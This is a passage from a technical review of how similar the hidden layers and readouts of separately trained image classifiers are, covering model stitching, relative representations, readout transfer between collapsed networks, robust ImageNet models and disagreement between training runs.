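The early grouping of classes could make Gram matrices informative, and it should recur between runs because it comes from similarities in the inputs. Both studies measured it in the activations. Self-duality suggests that the output weights would show it too, but self-duality describes the end of training, when the grouping has largely gone. Other differences between classes may grow late in training. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) maps the connections within each layer for every class and reports that the average maps of different classes keep moving apart in the terminal phase.

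Some methods already use output weights to describe classes. *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (2026) uses the rows of a trained readout as prototypes because the weights align with the class means. It sets aside the simplex property as irrelevant to its purpose. That property would, however, make it impossible to recover similarities between classes from the distances between rows, because the rows of a fully collapsed readout are all equally far apart.

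## Moving a readout from one network to another

If two networks have fully collapsed, a rotation and a rescaling should make their readouts interchangeable. The direct test is to attach the readout from one run to the hidden layer of another and look at the outputs.

Moving a readout without first aligning the hidden units fails because its weights are applied to the wrong units. In the three-class example, swapping the two hidden units while keeping the same readout changes the prediction. Separately trained networks differ by far more than one swap. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, joined the early layers of one CIFAR-10 network directly to the later layers of another run of the same design. The cross-entropy between the joined network's outputs and those of the second network averaged 4.69 for a 20-layer ResNet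 and 6.99 for a smaller network. Giving all ten classes equal probability would score 2.30, so the joined networks were assigning high probability to the wrong classes.

### Stitching two networks together

The usual repair is to insert a stitching layer, a simple map between the two parts, and train it while both networks stay frozen. In convolutional networks, this layer normally applies the same linear map to the channels at every image position. Stitching at the last hidden layer moves only the readout, while stitching earlier also moves the layers between the stitch and the readout.

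Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). They replaced the early layers of AlexNet with those of two other networks, one also trained on ImageNet and one trained on photographs of places. With no map between the networks, the error on ImageNet was above 99%, compared with 43% for AlexNet itself.

| Joined after | Error, early layers from ImageNet | Error, early layers from places |
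|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% |
| Layer 2 | 46% | 47% |
| Layer 3 | 46% | 50% |
| Layer 4 | 46% | 54% |
| Layer 5 | 50% | 65% |

These networks had similar but not identical designs. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, tested repeated runs of the same design. They define the stitching penalty of network A's early layers in network B as

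penalty = lowest error of (late layers of B ∘ s ∘ early layers of A) − error of B,

where s ranges over the permitted maps. For several ResNets, another convolutional network and a vision transformer, all tested on CIFAR-10, the penalty between two seeds was at most about 3 percentage points wherever they made the cut. The result was similar when the two networks had no training images in common.

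Unlike CKA, the penalty ignores features that the later layers don't need, because a stitching map can give them zero weight.

Csiszárik and colleagues stitched pairs of networks that predict 40 attributes of celebrity faces. The stitched networks kept between 99.8% and 100.1% of the second network's accuracy at all nine layers tested. Always guessing the more common answer already gives 87.6% of that accuracy, so these percentages overstate how well stitching works. When the early layers came from an ImageNet network instead, the figure fell to 97.0% at the last of the nine layers, a loss of about a quarter of the second network's advantage over guessing.

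### A trained map can do the work itself

The stitching map is trained with labels, so it might learn its own way to solve the task instead of translating between the networks. Bansal and colleagues checked this by stitching an untrained network's early layers to a trained network. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so a linear map can't make up for useless features. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also suggests stitching from a random network to measure unwanted learning. But a map that fails with random features can still use good features in a way that has little to do with how the second network normally works.

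The objection is decisive at the last hidden layer. Let W be network B's readout for ten classes and 512 hidden units, let h be network A's activations at that layer, and let S be the stitching map. The stitched network computes WSh plus a bias. If the ten rows of W are linearly independent, some S makes WS equal to any ten-row weight matrix. (For a centred readout, nine independent rows are enough.) Training S on the labels is then equivalent to training a new readout for network A, and it would work just as well if W were random, so a good score is no evidence about B's output weights.

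When the networks are joined at an earlier layer, B's remaining layers restrict the map more, but high accuracy may still not mean that the activations match. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small ResNets could be stitched with high accuracy even when the layer supplying the activations came much later in its network than the layer it replaced. They suspected that the map was producing activations that differed from the expected ones but happened to give similar answers.

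Balogh and Jelasity (2024) tested this suspicion in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, using ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10. They checked how often each method rates a layer as most similar to itself, then how often it identifies the corresponding layer in another run.

| Method | Same layer, ResNet | Same layer, transformer | Other run, ResNet | Other run, transformer |
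|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map trained on the task | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Map fitted to activations, judged by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Map fitted to activations, judged by closeness of fit | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

When stitching was trained on the task, some other layer often scored as a better replacement for a given layer than the original did. Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognise when a layer's activations fall outside their normal range. In most cases, the detectors separated stitched activations from normal ones almost perfectly, even though the stitched networks were accurate. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself and started from the identity map. Balogh and Jelasity still consider the method useful for showing that two layers are incompatible,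 because a failure is informative when the map has so much freedom.

### Fitting the map to activations alone

One reply is to leave the labels out. Direct matching chooses a matrix M and a vector c that minimise the average of

‖Mh_A + c − h_B‖²

over a sample of inputs, and uses B's later layers only afterwards, to measure accuracy. On the celebrity faces, Csiszárik and colleagues found that this kept at least 98.7% of the accuracy at every layer. On CIFAR-10 it worked at many layers, but accuracy collapsed at several layers of the ResNet where task training had succeeded. At later layers, a rotation did as well as an unrestricted linear map.

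Direct matching can be too strict because it counts errors in directions that the later layers ignore. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) makes this criticism and proposes a compromise, in which the stitched network must match B's activations at every layer from the join to the last hidden layer.

An unrestricted least-squares fit treats each target separately, so predicting h_B from h_A and then applying W gives exactly the same result as predicting B's logits directly from h_A. The transfer therefore tests whether A's hidden layer contains the information in B's logits in linear form, not whether B's weights suit A's geometry. Restricting the fit to a rotation makes the test stricter, because a rotation leaves the readout's Gram matrix unchanged. A rotation can work well only if the two hidden layers have nearly the same shape in the directions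 that the readout uses.

### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

Another approach avoids fitting a map by changing the coordinates. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, choose a set of training examples as anchors and describe each input x by its similarity to them:

r(x) = (cos(h(x), h(a₁)), cos(h(x), h(a₂)), …),

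where a₁, a₂ and so on are the anchors. The anchors are the same examples in every network, so the first number always means "similarity to the first anchor", however the hidden units are numbered. A readout trained on these numbers in one network can be attached to another without further training.

In the three-class example, take an input with h = (2, 1) and anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its relative representation is (0.89, 0.45). Rotating the layer by 90 degrees moves the input and both anchors together, so these numbers do not change. The earlier stretch changes them to (0.99, 0.12). The method therefore assumes that runs differ only by rotations, reflections and a uniform scaling. A shift of all the activations would also change the cosines, so the layers need to be centred. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) replaces the cosine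 with a whitened inner product. In its exact form, this product does not change under any invertible linear map, including the stretch.

Moschella and colleagues trained autoencoders from five seeds and paired each encoder with the decoders of the other runs. The table gives the mean squared error of the reconstructed images.

| Data | Input to the decoder | Own decoder | Another run's decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
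| MNIST | Activations | 0.66 | 97.79 |
| MNIST | Relative representation | 1.18 | 2.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | Activations | 1.94 | 86.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | Relative representation | 2.83 | 5.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | Activations | 2.13 | 97.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | Relative representation | 3.50 | 18.03 |

Relative representations remove most of the damage but make reconstructions within a single network somewhat worse. On CIFAR-100 the result varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 12.46.

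The classification experiment used four pretrained image networks of different designs. On ImageNet, classifiers trained on relative representations had F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 73 to 82% with the network they were trained on, but only 31 to 62% with another. Two classifiers trained on ordinary activations scored below 0.1% when moved to another network. Transfer with relative representations clearly works, but a loss of 20 points or more is large. Since the networks differed in design, we can't tell from this experiment how much would be lost between two runs of the same one.

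Relative representations would also make it possible to compare single output weights across runs without pairing hidden units, which is normally impossible, because each column of a readout trained on them belongs to one anchor. But the similarities to different anchors overlap heavily, so many different sets of weights would give nearly the same logits. A fair comparison would need few anchors or a penalty on large weights.

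The rows of a readout can also serve as shared reference points. *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* trains a small network to connect an image encoder to a text encoder, using class weight vectors in place of images. With the weights for 1,000 ImageNet classes, the combined system identified 89% of CIFAR-10 images but only 12% of flower images. With weights from a much larger version of ImageNet, it identified 94% and 63%.

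Anchors may not be necessary. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) looks for a rotation between two networks without using information about which activations come from the same input. In many cases, the stitched networks were about as accurate as with a rotation fitted to 1,024 matched examples. The method can't work for a fully collapsed layer with balanced classes, because exchanging two classes leaves the simplex unchanged. Where it works, the layers must retain some differences between classes that recur across runs.

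### Carrying readouts between five collapsed networks

Truong and Phan used a rotation to move readouts between five networks that differ only in seed. Each has five hidden layers of 512 ReLU units and classifies handwritten digits. To induce collapse, they trained the networks for 200 epochs with the softmax loss and then with a squared-error loss, using targets of 1 for the right digit and 0 for the others. They compared the networks when variation within classes fell below a fixed threshold, which happened between epochs 335 and 360.

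Call the network that supplies the readout the donor, B, and the one that receives it the recipient, A. Truong and Phan recorded both networks' last hidden activations on the same calibration images, usually 1,000 of them, and subtracted the averages μ_B and μ_A. An orthogonal Procrustes fit then gave the rotation Q (possibly with a reflection) that minimises ‖X_B Q − X_A‖, where each row of X_A and X_B holds the centred activations for one image. The readout in the recipient's coordinates is

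W̃ = W_B Q,

b̃ = b_B + W_B μ_B − W̃ μ_A.

The bias needs correcting because the two layers have different average activations. Suppose the averages are (1, 3) in the donor and (3, 2) in the recipient, and Q swaps the two units. A donor class with weights (2, 0) and a bias of −1 has a logit of 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 at the donor's average. Swapping the weights gives (0, 2), and with the old bias the logit at the recipient's average would be 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. The formula changes the bias to −1 + 2 − 4 = −3, which brings the logit back to 1.

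Truong and Phan applied the new readout to the donor's activations, moved into the recipient's coordinates. It reproduced the donor's logits to within rounding error, which confirms only the algebra. The real test was applying it to the recipient's activations on 2,000 images left out of the fit. The table shows the relative error in reproducing the donor's logits.

| Donor | Recipient 0 | Recipient 1 | Recipient 2 | Recipient 3 | Recipient 4 |
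|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 12.8% | 14.0% | 17.3% | 16.1% |
| 1 | 12.9% | – | 12.4% | 17.1% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 12.9% | – | 14.2% | 13.7% |
| 3 | 19.0% | 19.5% | 14.7% | – | 16.9% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 16.6% | 13.9% | 16.9% | – |

These errors barely changed when they drew new calibration images. In the three networks they examined, the calibration activations occupied only 45 to 50 of the 512 dimensions, so the fit did not determine the rotation in the remaining dimensions. Randomising the rotation in those dimensions had no measurable effect on the logits. The error therefore comes from a real mismatch within the dimensions that the networks use.

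Truong and Phan report errors in the logits but not how many digits the transferred readouts classify correctly. Those errors still give a rough limit on how many predictions could change. If the donor's logits were exactly 1 for the right digit and 0 for the others, an error would need a length of at least 0.71 to change the predicted digit, for instance by lowering the right logit by 0.5 and raising a wrong one by 0.5. If the reported figures are root-mean-square errors, at most about 3% of images could have an error that large for the best pair, and 8% for the worst. Real logits are not exactly 1 and 0, so the limit is approximate, but most predictions probably stay the same after the transfer.

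Collapse makes this an easy case because it pushes both readouts towards the same figure. The study also lacks an important baseline, the distance between the recipient's logits and the donor's when the recipient keeps its own readout. Two networks trained on the same digits will disagree slightly anyway. If their ordinary logits also differ by about 15%, the transferred readout reproduces the donor's logits no better than the recipient's own readout does, and the transfer gives no evidence that anything specific to the donor carried over.

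### Identifying the donor

Truong and Phan then asked whether they could identify the donor of a transferred readout. For each recipient, they ran the four possible donors' readouts on 1,000 images and summarised each readout in a ten-by-ten table of average logits. They subtracted each image's mean logit and scaled each table to length 1. They then made a second set of tables from 1,000 other images and matched each one to the closest table in the first set, using 1 minus the cosine as the distance.

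All 20 matches were correct, but the tables were very similar. The nearest wrong donor was only 0.0055 to 0.0112 further away than the right one, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.99 between different donors.

To remove what the donors have in common, Truong and Phan subtracted the average of the four tables in the first set from every table. All 20 matches were still correct, and the gap grew to between 0.86 and 1.30. Most of this increase follows from the subtraction, though they describe the margins as large. Four tables with their average removed must sum to zero, like the class vectors in a simplex. If they have equal lengths, their average cosine is −1/3 and their average cosine distance is 1.33, even if the original differences were tiny. The large gaps show that the differences repeat reliably from one set of images to the next, but they don't measure the size of those differences.

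The 20 pairs are not independent tests, so the p-value of 0.0083 comes from reassigning the five donor labels in all 120 possible ways. Only the true labelling gets all 20 matches right, which gives p = 1/120, the lowest value possible with five donors.

Both tables for a pair also use the same weights, rotation and recipient, and differ only in the images. Given enough images, any readouts that are not identical should pass this test, and the error in that pair's rotation could be part of what identifies the donor. Matching a donor's table in one recipient to its table in another would be a more demanding test, because the error in the rotation would then differ.

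Truong and Phan also tried to identify donors from accuracy on each digit alone. They were right 25% of the time, the same as guessing among four. This rules out the simple explanation they were testing for, but it also suggests that the differences between these readouts have little effect on which digits they get right. The task is so easy that accuracy can't vary much. The study gives good evidence that five small networks remain distinguishable after collapse, but it provides no evidence that their differences affect behaviour.

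They call a donor's structure detectable if a measurement can recover it, transplantable if it can be moved into another network and remain there, and causally persistent if it keeps influencing that network during further training. Their experiments address only detectability. To test the other two, they propose installing an aligned donor readout in a recipient network, resuming training and tracking the donor's table. As controls, they would make equally large changes that carry no donor structure.

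### Early and late layers from one run

Within a single run, parts of a network from different times can work together without a map between them. *Feature Dynamics as Implicit Data Augmentation* (Ruan, Gai and Zhang, 2025) trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and joined its early layers from one epoch to its later layers from another. When the later layers came from epoch 300, training accuracy was above 98% with early layers from any epoch between 150 and 500.

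This is probably because the units keep their identities. Between epochs 150 and 300, the weights changed by only about 7% of their total length, so unit 17, for example, was still recognisably the same unit. Networks trained from different seeds do not share a numbering of units in this way. The failure of direct transfer between runs therefore does not show that later layers cannot tolerate any change in their input.

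Accuracy fell steadily when later layers from epoch 1,000 were combined with early layers from progressively earlier epochs, back to epoch 300, although it hardly changed on MNIST. Predictions also became less consistent across epochs when 40% of the training labels were random. Ruan and colleagues conclude that compatibility between epochs depends on meaningful labels. However, a network that has memorised random labels may have less stable predictions in general, so even a small drift in its early layers would change more of them.

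## Robust ImageNet models with similar features and different predictions

Image classifiers trained to resist attacks provide the strongest evidence that networks with very similar last hidden layers can learn non-equivalent readouts and so make different predictions. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, found that more robust ImageNet classifiers had more similar hidden layers but agreed less often in their predictions.

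### Adversarial training and universal features

A change to an image that is too small to see can make an ordinary classifier give the wrong answer. To find such a change, an attacker looks for the δ that maximises

loss(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where x is the image, y is its correct class and ε limits the size of the change. Adversarial training attacks the training images in this way and trains the network on the results. A larger ε makes the network more robust but usually less accurate on ordinary images.

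Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, concluded that robust networks tend towards the same representations whatever their architecture. They first had to deal with a flaw in the usual comparisons, which Jones explains in the post *a better index of similarity*. If one network has a unit for cats' ears and another a unit for cats' tails, the two units correlate because most pictures of cats show both.

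Jones and colleagues solved this problem with inverted images. They started from a picture of another class, such as a toucan, and adjusted its pixels until the network's last hidden activations nearly matched those for a cat picture. A network that relies on tails should produce a toucan with a cat's tail, which would not activate the ear unit of a network that relies on ears. Across nine ImageNet architectures, the average CKA was 0.67 on ordinary images but quite low on inverted ones, where it rose as the networks became more robust. They called the idea that robust networks converge on similar features the modified universality hypothesis.

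### Comparing layers and predictions

Klabunde and colleagues tested the hypothesis on both predictions and hidden layers. They used seven convolutional architectures on ImageNet, with ε from 0 (ordinary training) to 3. Some levels were missing one or two architectures. They also used four architectures on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset, and seven on CIFAR-10, where they stopped at ε = 1 because the images are smaller.

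The study compared networks only when they had the same training data and the same ε. It included one network of each architecture at each ε, so the two networks in a pair always had different architectures. It therefore does not show how much two training runs of the same robust architecture would disagree.

They compared the last hidden layers using linear CKA, Procrustes, the Jaccard overlap of the ten nearest neighbours, and representation topology divergence, which compares topological features such as clusters and loops in the two sets of activations. They also measured the outputs' agreement, the share of images that both networks put in the same class, and compared the predicted probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages each network's KL divergence from the mean of the two.

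| Data | Hidden layers on ordinary images | Hidden layers on inverted images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Similarity rises with robustness on all four measures | Similarity rises with robustness |
| ImageNet100 | Similarity is high, but only Jaccard correlates significantly with robustness | Similarity rises with robustness |
| CIFAR-10 | Similarity is lower, and only Jaccard correlates significantly with robustness | Similarity rises with robustness |

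On ordinary images, average agreement between models' predictions fell as robustness rose, and the divergence between their predicted probabilities varied more from pair to pair. Klabunde and colleagues plot the agreement rates but don't give numerical values.

On inverted images, agreement instead rose with robustness for both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The images themselves may explain part of this rise. An inverted image from an ordinary network looks almost exactly like the picture it started from, so a second network may well classify it as that picture. Inverted images from robust networks contain visible parts of the target, such as a fish's fins, which other networks can also recognise.

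The CIFAR-10 result seems to conflict with *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022), which found that adversarial training made different CIFAR-10 architectures much more alike. But that paper's measure also uses inverted images, and Klabunde and colleagues found the same trend on those images.

The networks also differed in how well they withstood attacks. At ε = 3, six of the seven ImageNet networks lost less than 4 points of accuracy under attack. The networks with the largest ε on the other two datasets lost between 21 and 44 points. If the test attacks were equally strong, some of the exceptions may have occurred because the networks never became very robust.

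### Agreement and lower accuracy

Robust networks make more mistakes, which gives them more opportunities to disagree. From ordinary training to ε = 3, the average error of the seven ImageNet networks rose from 24.4% to 37.0%. For two of them, the accuracies alone imply the following limits:

| | Ordinary training | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 62.8% |
| Accuracy of Wide ResNet-50-2 | 77.0% | 66.9% |
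| Highest possible agreement | 98.8% | 95.9% |
| Agreement if their errors were unrelated | 58.4% | 42.0% |
| Lowest possible agreement | 52.8% | 29.7% |

Klabunde and colleagues point out that agreement was well below the maximum possible, so differences in accuracy did not force it to be that low. They also found that agreement rose with robustness when measured as a position between the lowest and highest possible values, but they give this result little weight because the lowest value requires an unlikely pattern of errors. However, the agreement expected from unrelated errors also falls, by 16 points in this example, so a drop in raw agreement does not show that the networks' decisions became less alike.

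Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* that two runs of the same design disagree, on average, as often as a single run is wrong, if the runs are jointly well calibrated. Suppose 70% of runs call an image a cat and 30% call it a dog. Two random runs then disagree with a probability of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. Calibration means that 70% of such images really are cats and 30% are dogs, so the average error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 42%.

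If this held for robust networks, two runs with 37% error would disagree on about 37% of images. The theorem does not cover pairs with different architectures, and adversarial training may disrupt the calibration. Still, lower accuracy could explain much of the drop in agreement without any change in how similar the readouts are.

### Similar layers where predictions differ

Hidden layers could be similar overall but different on the images where the networks' predictions differ. Klabunde and colleagues tested this on the ImageNet networks with ε = 3 by measuring similarity separately on images where the two predictions agreed and where they disagreed. CKA, Procrustes and the topological measure all gave higher similarity for the images with different predictions. Jaccard similarity was slightly lower there, but the medians differed by less than one neighbour out of ten.

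The higher CKA may be partly due to the number of images. The earlier formula for unrelated random activations gives a layer with 2,048 units a CKA of about 0.23 on 7,000 images and 0.41 on 3,000. If the networks disagreed on the smaller group of images, that group's CKA would be biased upwards, but by less than these figures suggest, because real activations vary mostly along fewer directions than random ones.

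The test makes it unlikely that large differences between the hidden layers cause the disagreement. Small differences in directions that the readout uses could still cause it, because many of the images on which the networks disagree are probably close calls between two classes.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) also found that similarity was a poor indicator of function in simulated linear networks. How well one hidden layer predicted another depended mainly on the type of solution each network had reached, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function.

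### New readouts on the same features

Klabunde and colleagues then tested the readout by removing it from each ImageNet network with ε = 3 and training a new linear one on the frozen features, using ordinary training images for 30 epochs. With the new readouts, the networks' predictions agreed more often than before, and more often than those of the ordinary networks. The exception was a cluster of pairs involving ResNet-18, whose new readout performed poorly.

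The new readouts were less accurate on ordinary images and lost some robustness. Lower accuracy usually reduces agreement, so the rise in agreement is more convincing than the earlier fall. It shows that the features allow more agreement than the original readouts achieved. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this, proving that two representations similar enough for reconstructing the input are also similar for any task that the input determines. The proof covers what a readout could extract, which may differ from what the trained readout does extract.

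However, agreement can rise for uninteresting reasons. Two readouts that labeled every image a dog would agree perfectly. To a lesser degree, the same could happen here if the new readouts relied mainly on a few strong features and ignored the finer distinctions that the originals had learned. Comparing agreement at matched accuracy would help rule this out.

Klabunde and colleagues did not compare the weights. They could have compared the Gram matrices of the original readouts, even between architectures, because these all cover the same 1,000 classes. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that the choice of readout affects agreement, but it does not show which relations between classes differ.

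### Incomplete training or a different objective

Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the original readouts had not converged. Earlier layers tend to settle before later ones, so the readout may receive stable features only near the end of training.

If network B's activations are a rotation of network A's, and both readouts have reached the minimum of the same objective, the two networks must make identical predictions. With fixed features, the softmax loss plus weight decay has a single minimum. Rotating A's readout to match B's activations changes neither the logits nor the total size of the weights, so A's best readout, once rotated, is also the best for B.

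But the original and new readouts had different training objectives. The originals were trained on attacked images, and an attack depends on the whole network. Two networks can produce the same activations for an ordinary image but different activations for their own attacked versions of it. Their readouts could then converge fully and still disagree on ordinary images. The new readouts were all trained on the same ordinary images, with the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule. The experiment therefore changed the training images as well as giving the readouts a chance to converge on fixed features.

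To separate the two explanations, one could freeze the robust features and train new readouts on attacked images until the loss stops falling, again with one optimiser and schedule. If the new readouts agreed on ordinary images as often as the readouts from the original experiment, incomplete training would be the better explanation. If their agreement stayed near that of the original readouts, the adversarial objective would be the more likely cause.

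Klabunde and colleagues report new readouts only for the robust networks. Retraining the readouts of the ordinary networks would be a useful second control. Their original readouts were already trained on ordinary images, so a rise in agreement could not come from removing the attacks.

### How often ordinary runs disagree

Runs that differ only in their seed do not make identical predictions, which limits how much agreement one can expect from similar readouts. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) found substantial disagreement between runs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Disagreement was higher on misclassified images but also occurred on correctly classified ones.

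Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, measured the disagreement between pairs of runs of a 9-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Some pairs had entirely different seeds. Others had the same seed, but Jordan multiplied one starting weight in one of the networks by 1.001.

| Difference between the two runs | Disagreement after short training | Disagreement after 128 epochs |
|---|---|---|
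| One starting weight | 7.0–7.5% | 5.14% |
| All random seeds | About 8.5% | 5.19% |

After long training, the tiny change had almost the same effect as a new seed, so starting two runs from almost the same weights is not enough to make their predictions agree. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *The Butterfly Effect* that extremely small changes early in training reliably make runs diverge, and found that this sensitivity fades quickly as training continues.

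The same images still tend to be difficult in every run, which is another kind of agreement that may come from the data. In Jordan's main experiment, 60,000 runs of 64 epochs averaged 94.42% accuracy. If every image had the same 5.6% chance of being misclassified, two independent runs would disagree on at least 10.5% of images. The measured figure is only about 5% because of this shared difficulty.

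On a difficult image, however, the result in any one run is close to a coin flip with a fixed bias. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would classify both correctly, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Among about 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed by more than 2 percentage points from the rate expected under independence.

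If some runs had a readout that strongly favoured cats over dogs, errors on many cat and dog images would be correlated across runs. Jordan's results make large differences of this kind unlikely between ordinary CIFAR-10 runs, though the test could miss many small ones.

Overall accuracy also varied little between runs. Its standard deviation was 0.149 percentage points on the test set, and Jordan estimates that it would be only 0.033 points on unlimited new images of the same kind. For 1,000 ResNet-18 runs on ImageNet, the corresponding estimate was 0.034 points, compared with 0.257 points on sketches of the same classes. Runs that are about equally accurate on familiar kinds of images can therefore differ more on unfamiliar ones.

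Robustness can vary much more than accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured certified robustness, which requires a proof that no small change to an image can alter the prediction. It found a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points across ten seeds, with a gap of 83 points between the best and worst. This is a good reason to include several seeds of each architecture in comparisons like the one by Klabunde and colleagues, although the paper did not test the ImageNet networks they compared.

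More recent work still finds large differences in predictions between models with similar accuracy. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measures ambiguity, the share of cases that receive conflicting predictions anywhere in a set of models. It reports ambiguity of up to about 50% on one dataset and typically below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Ambiguity is usually higher than the disagreement between two runs because a conflict between any two models in the set counts. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that in medicine, the random seed can determine the prediction for some patients.

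Jordan's ImageNet networks averaged 71.0% accuracy. If they were well calibrated as a group, two of them would disagree about as often as one of them is wrong, so they would agree on only about 71% of validation images. This is a rough ceiling for agreement between runs. A transferred or retrained readout that reached it would match another run's predictions about as well as an ordinary new run does.
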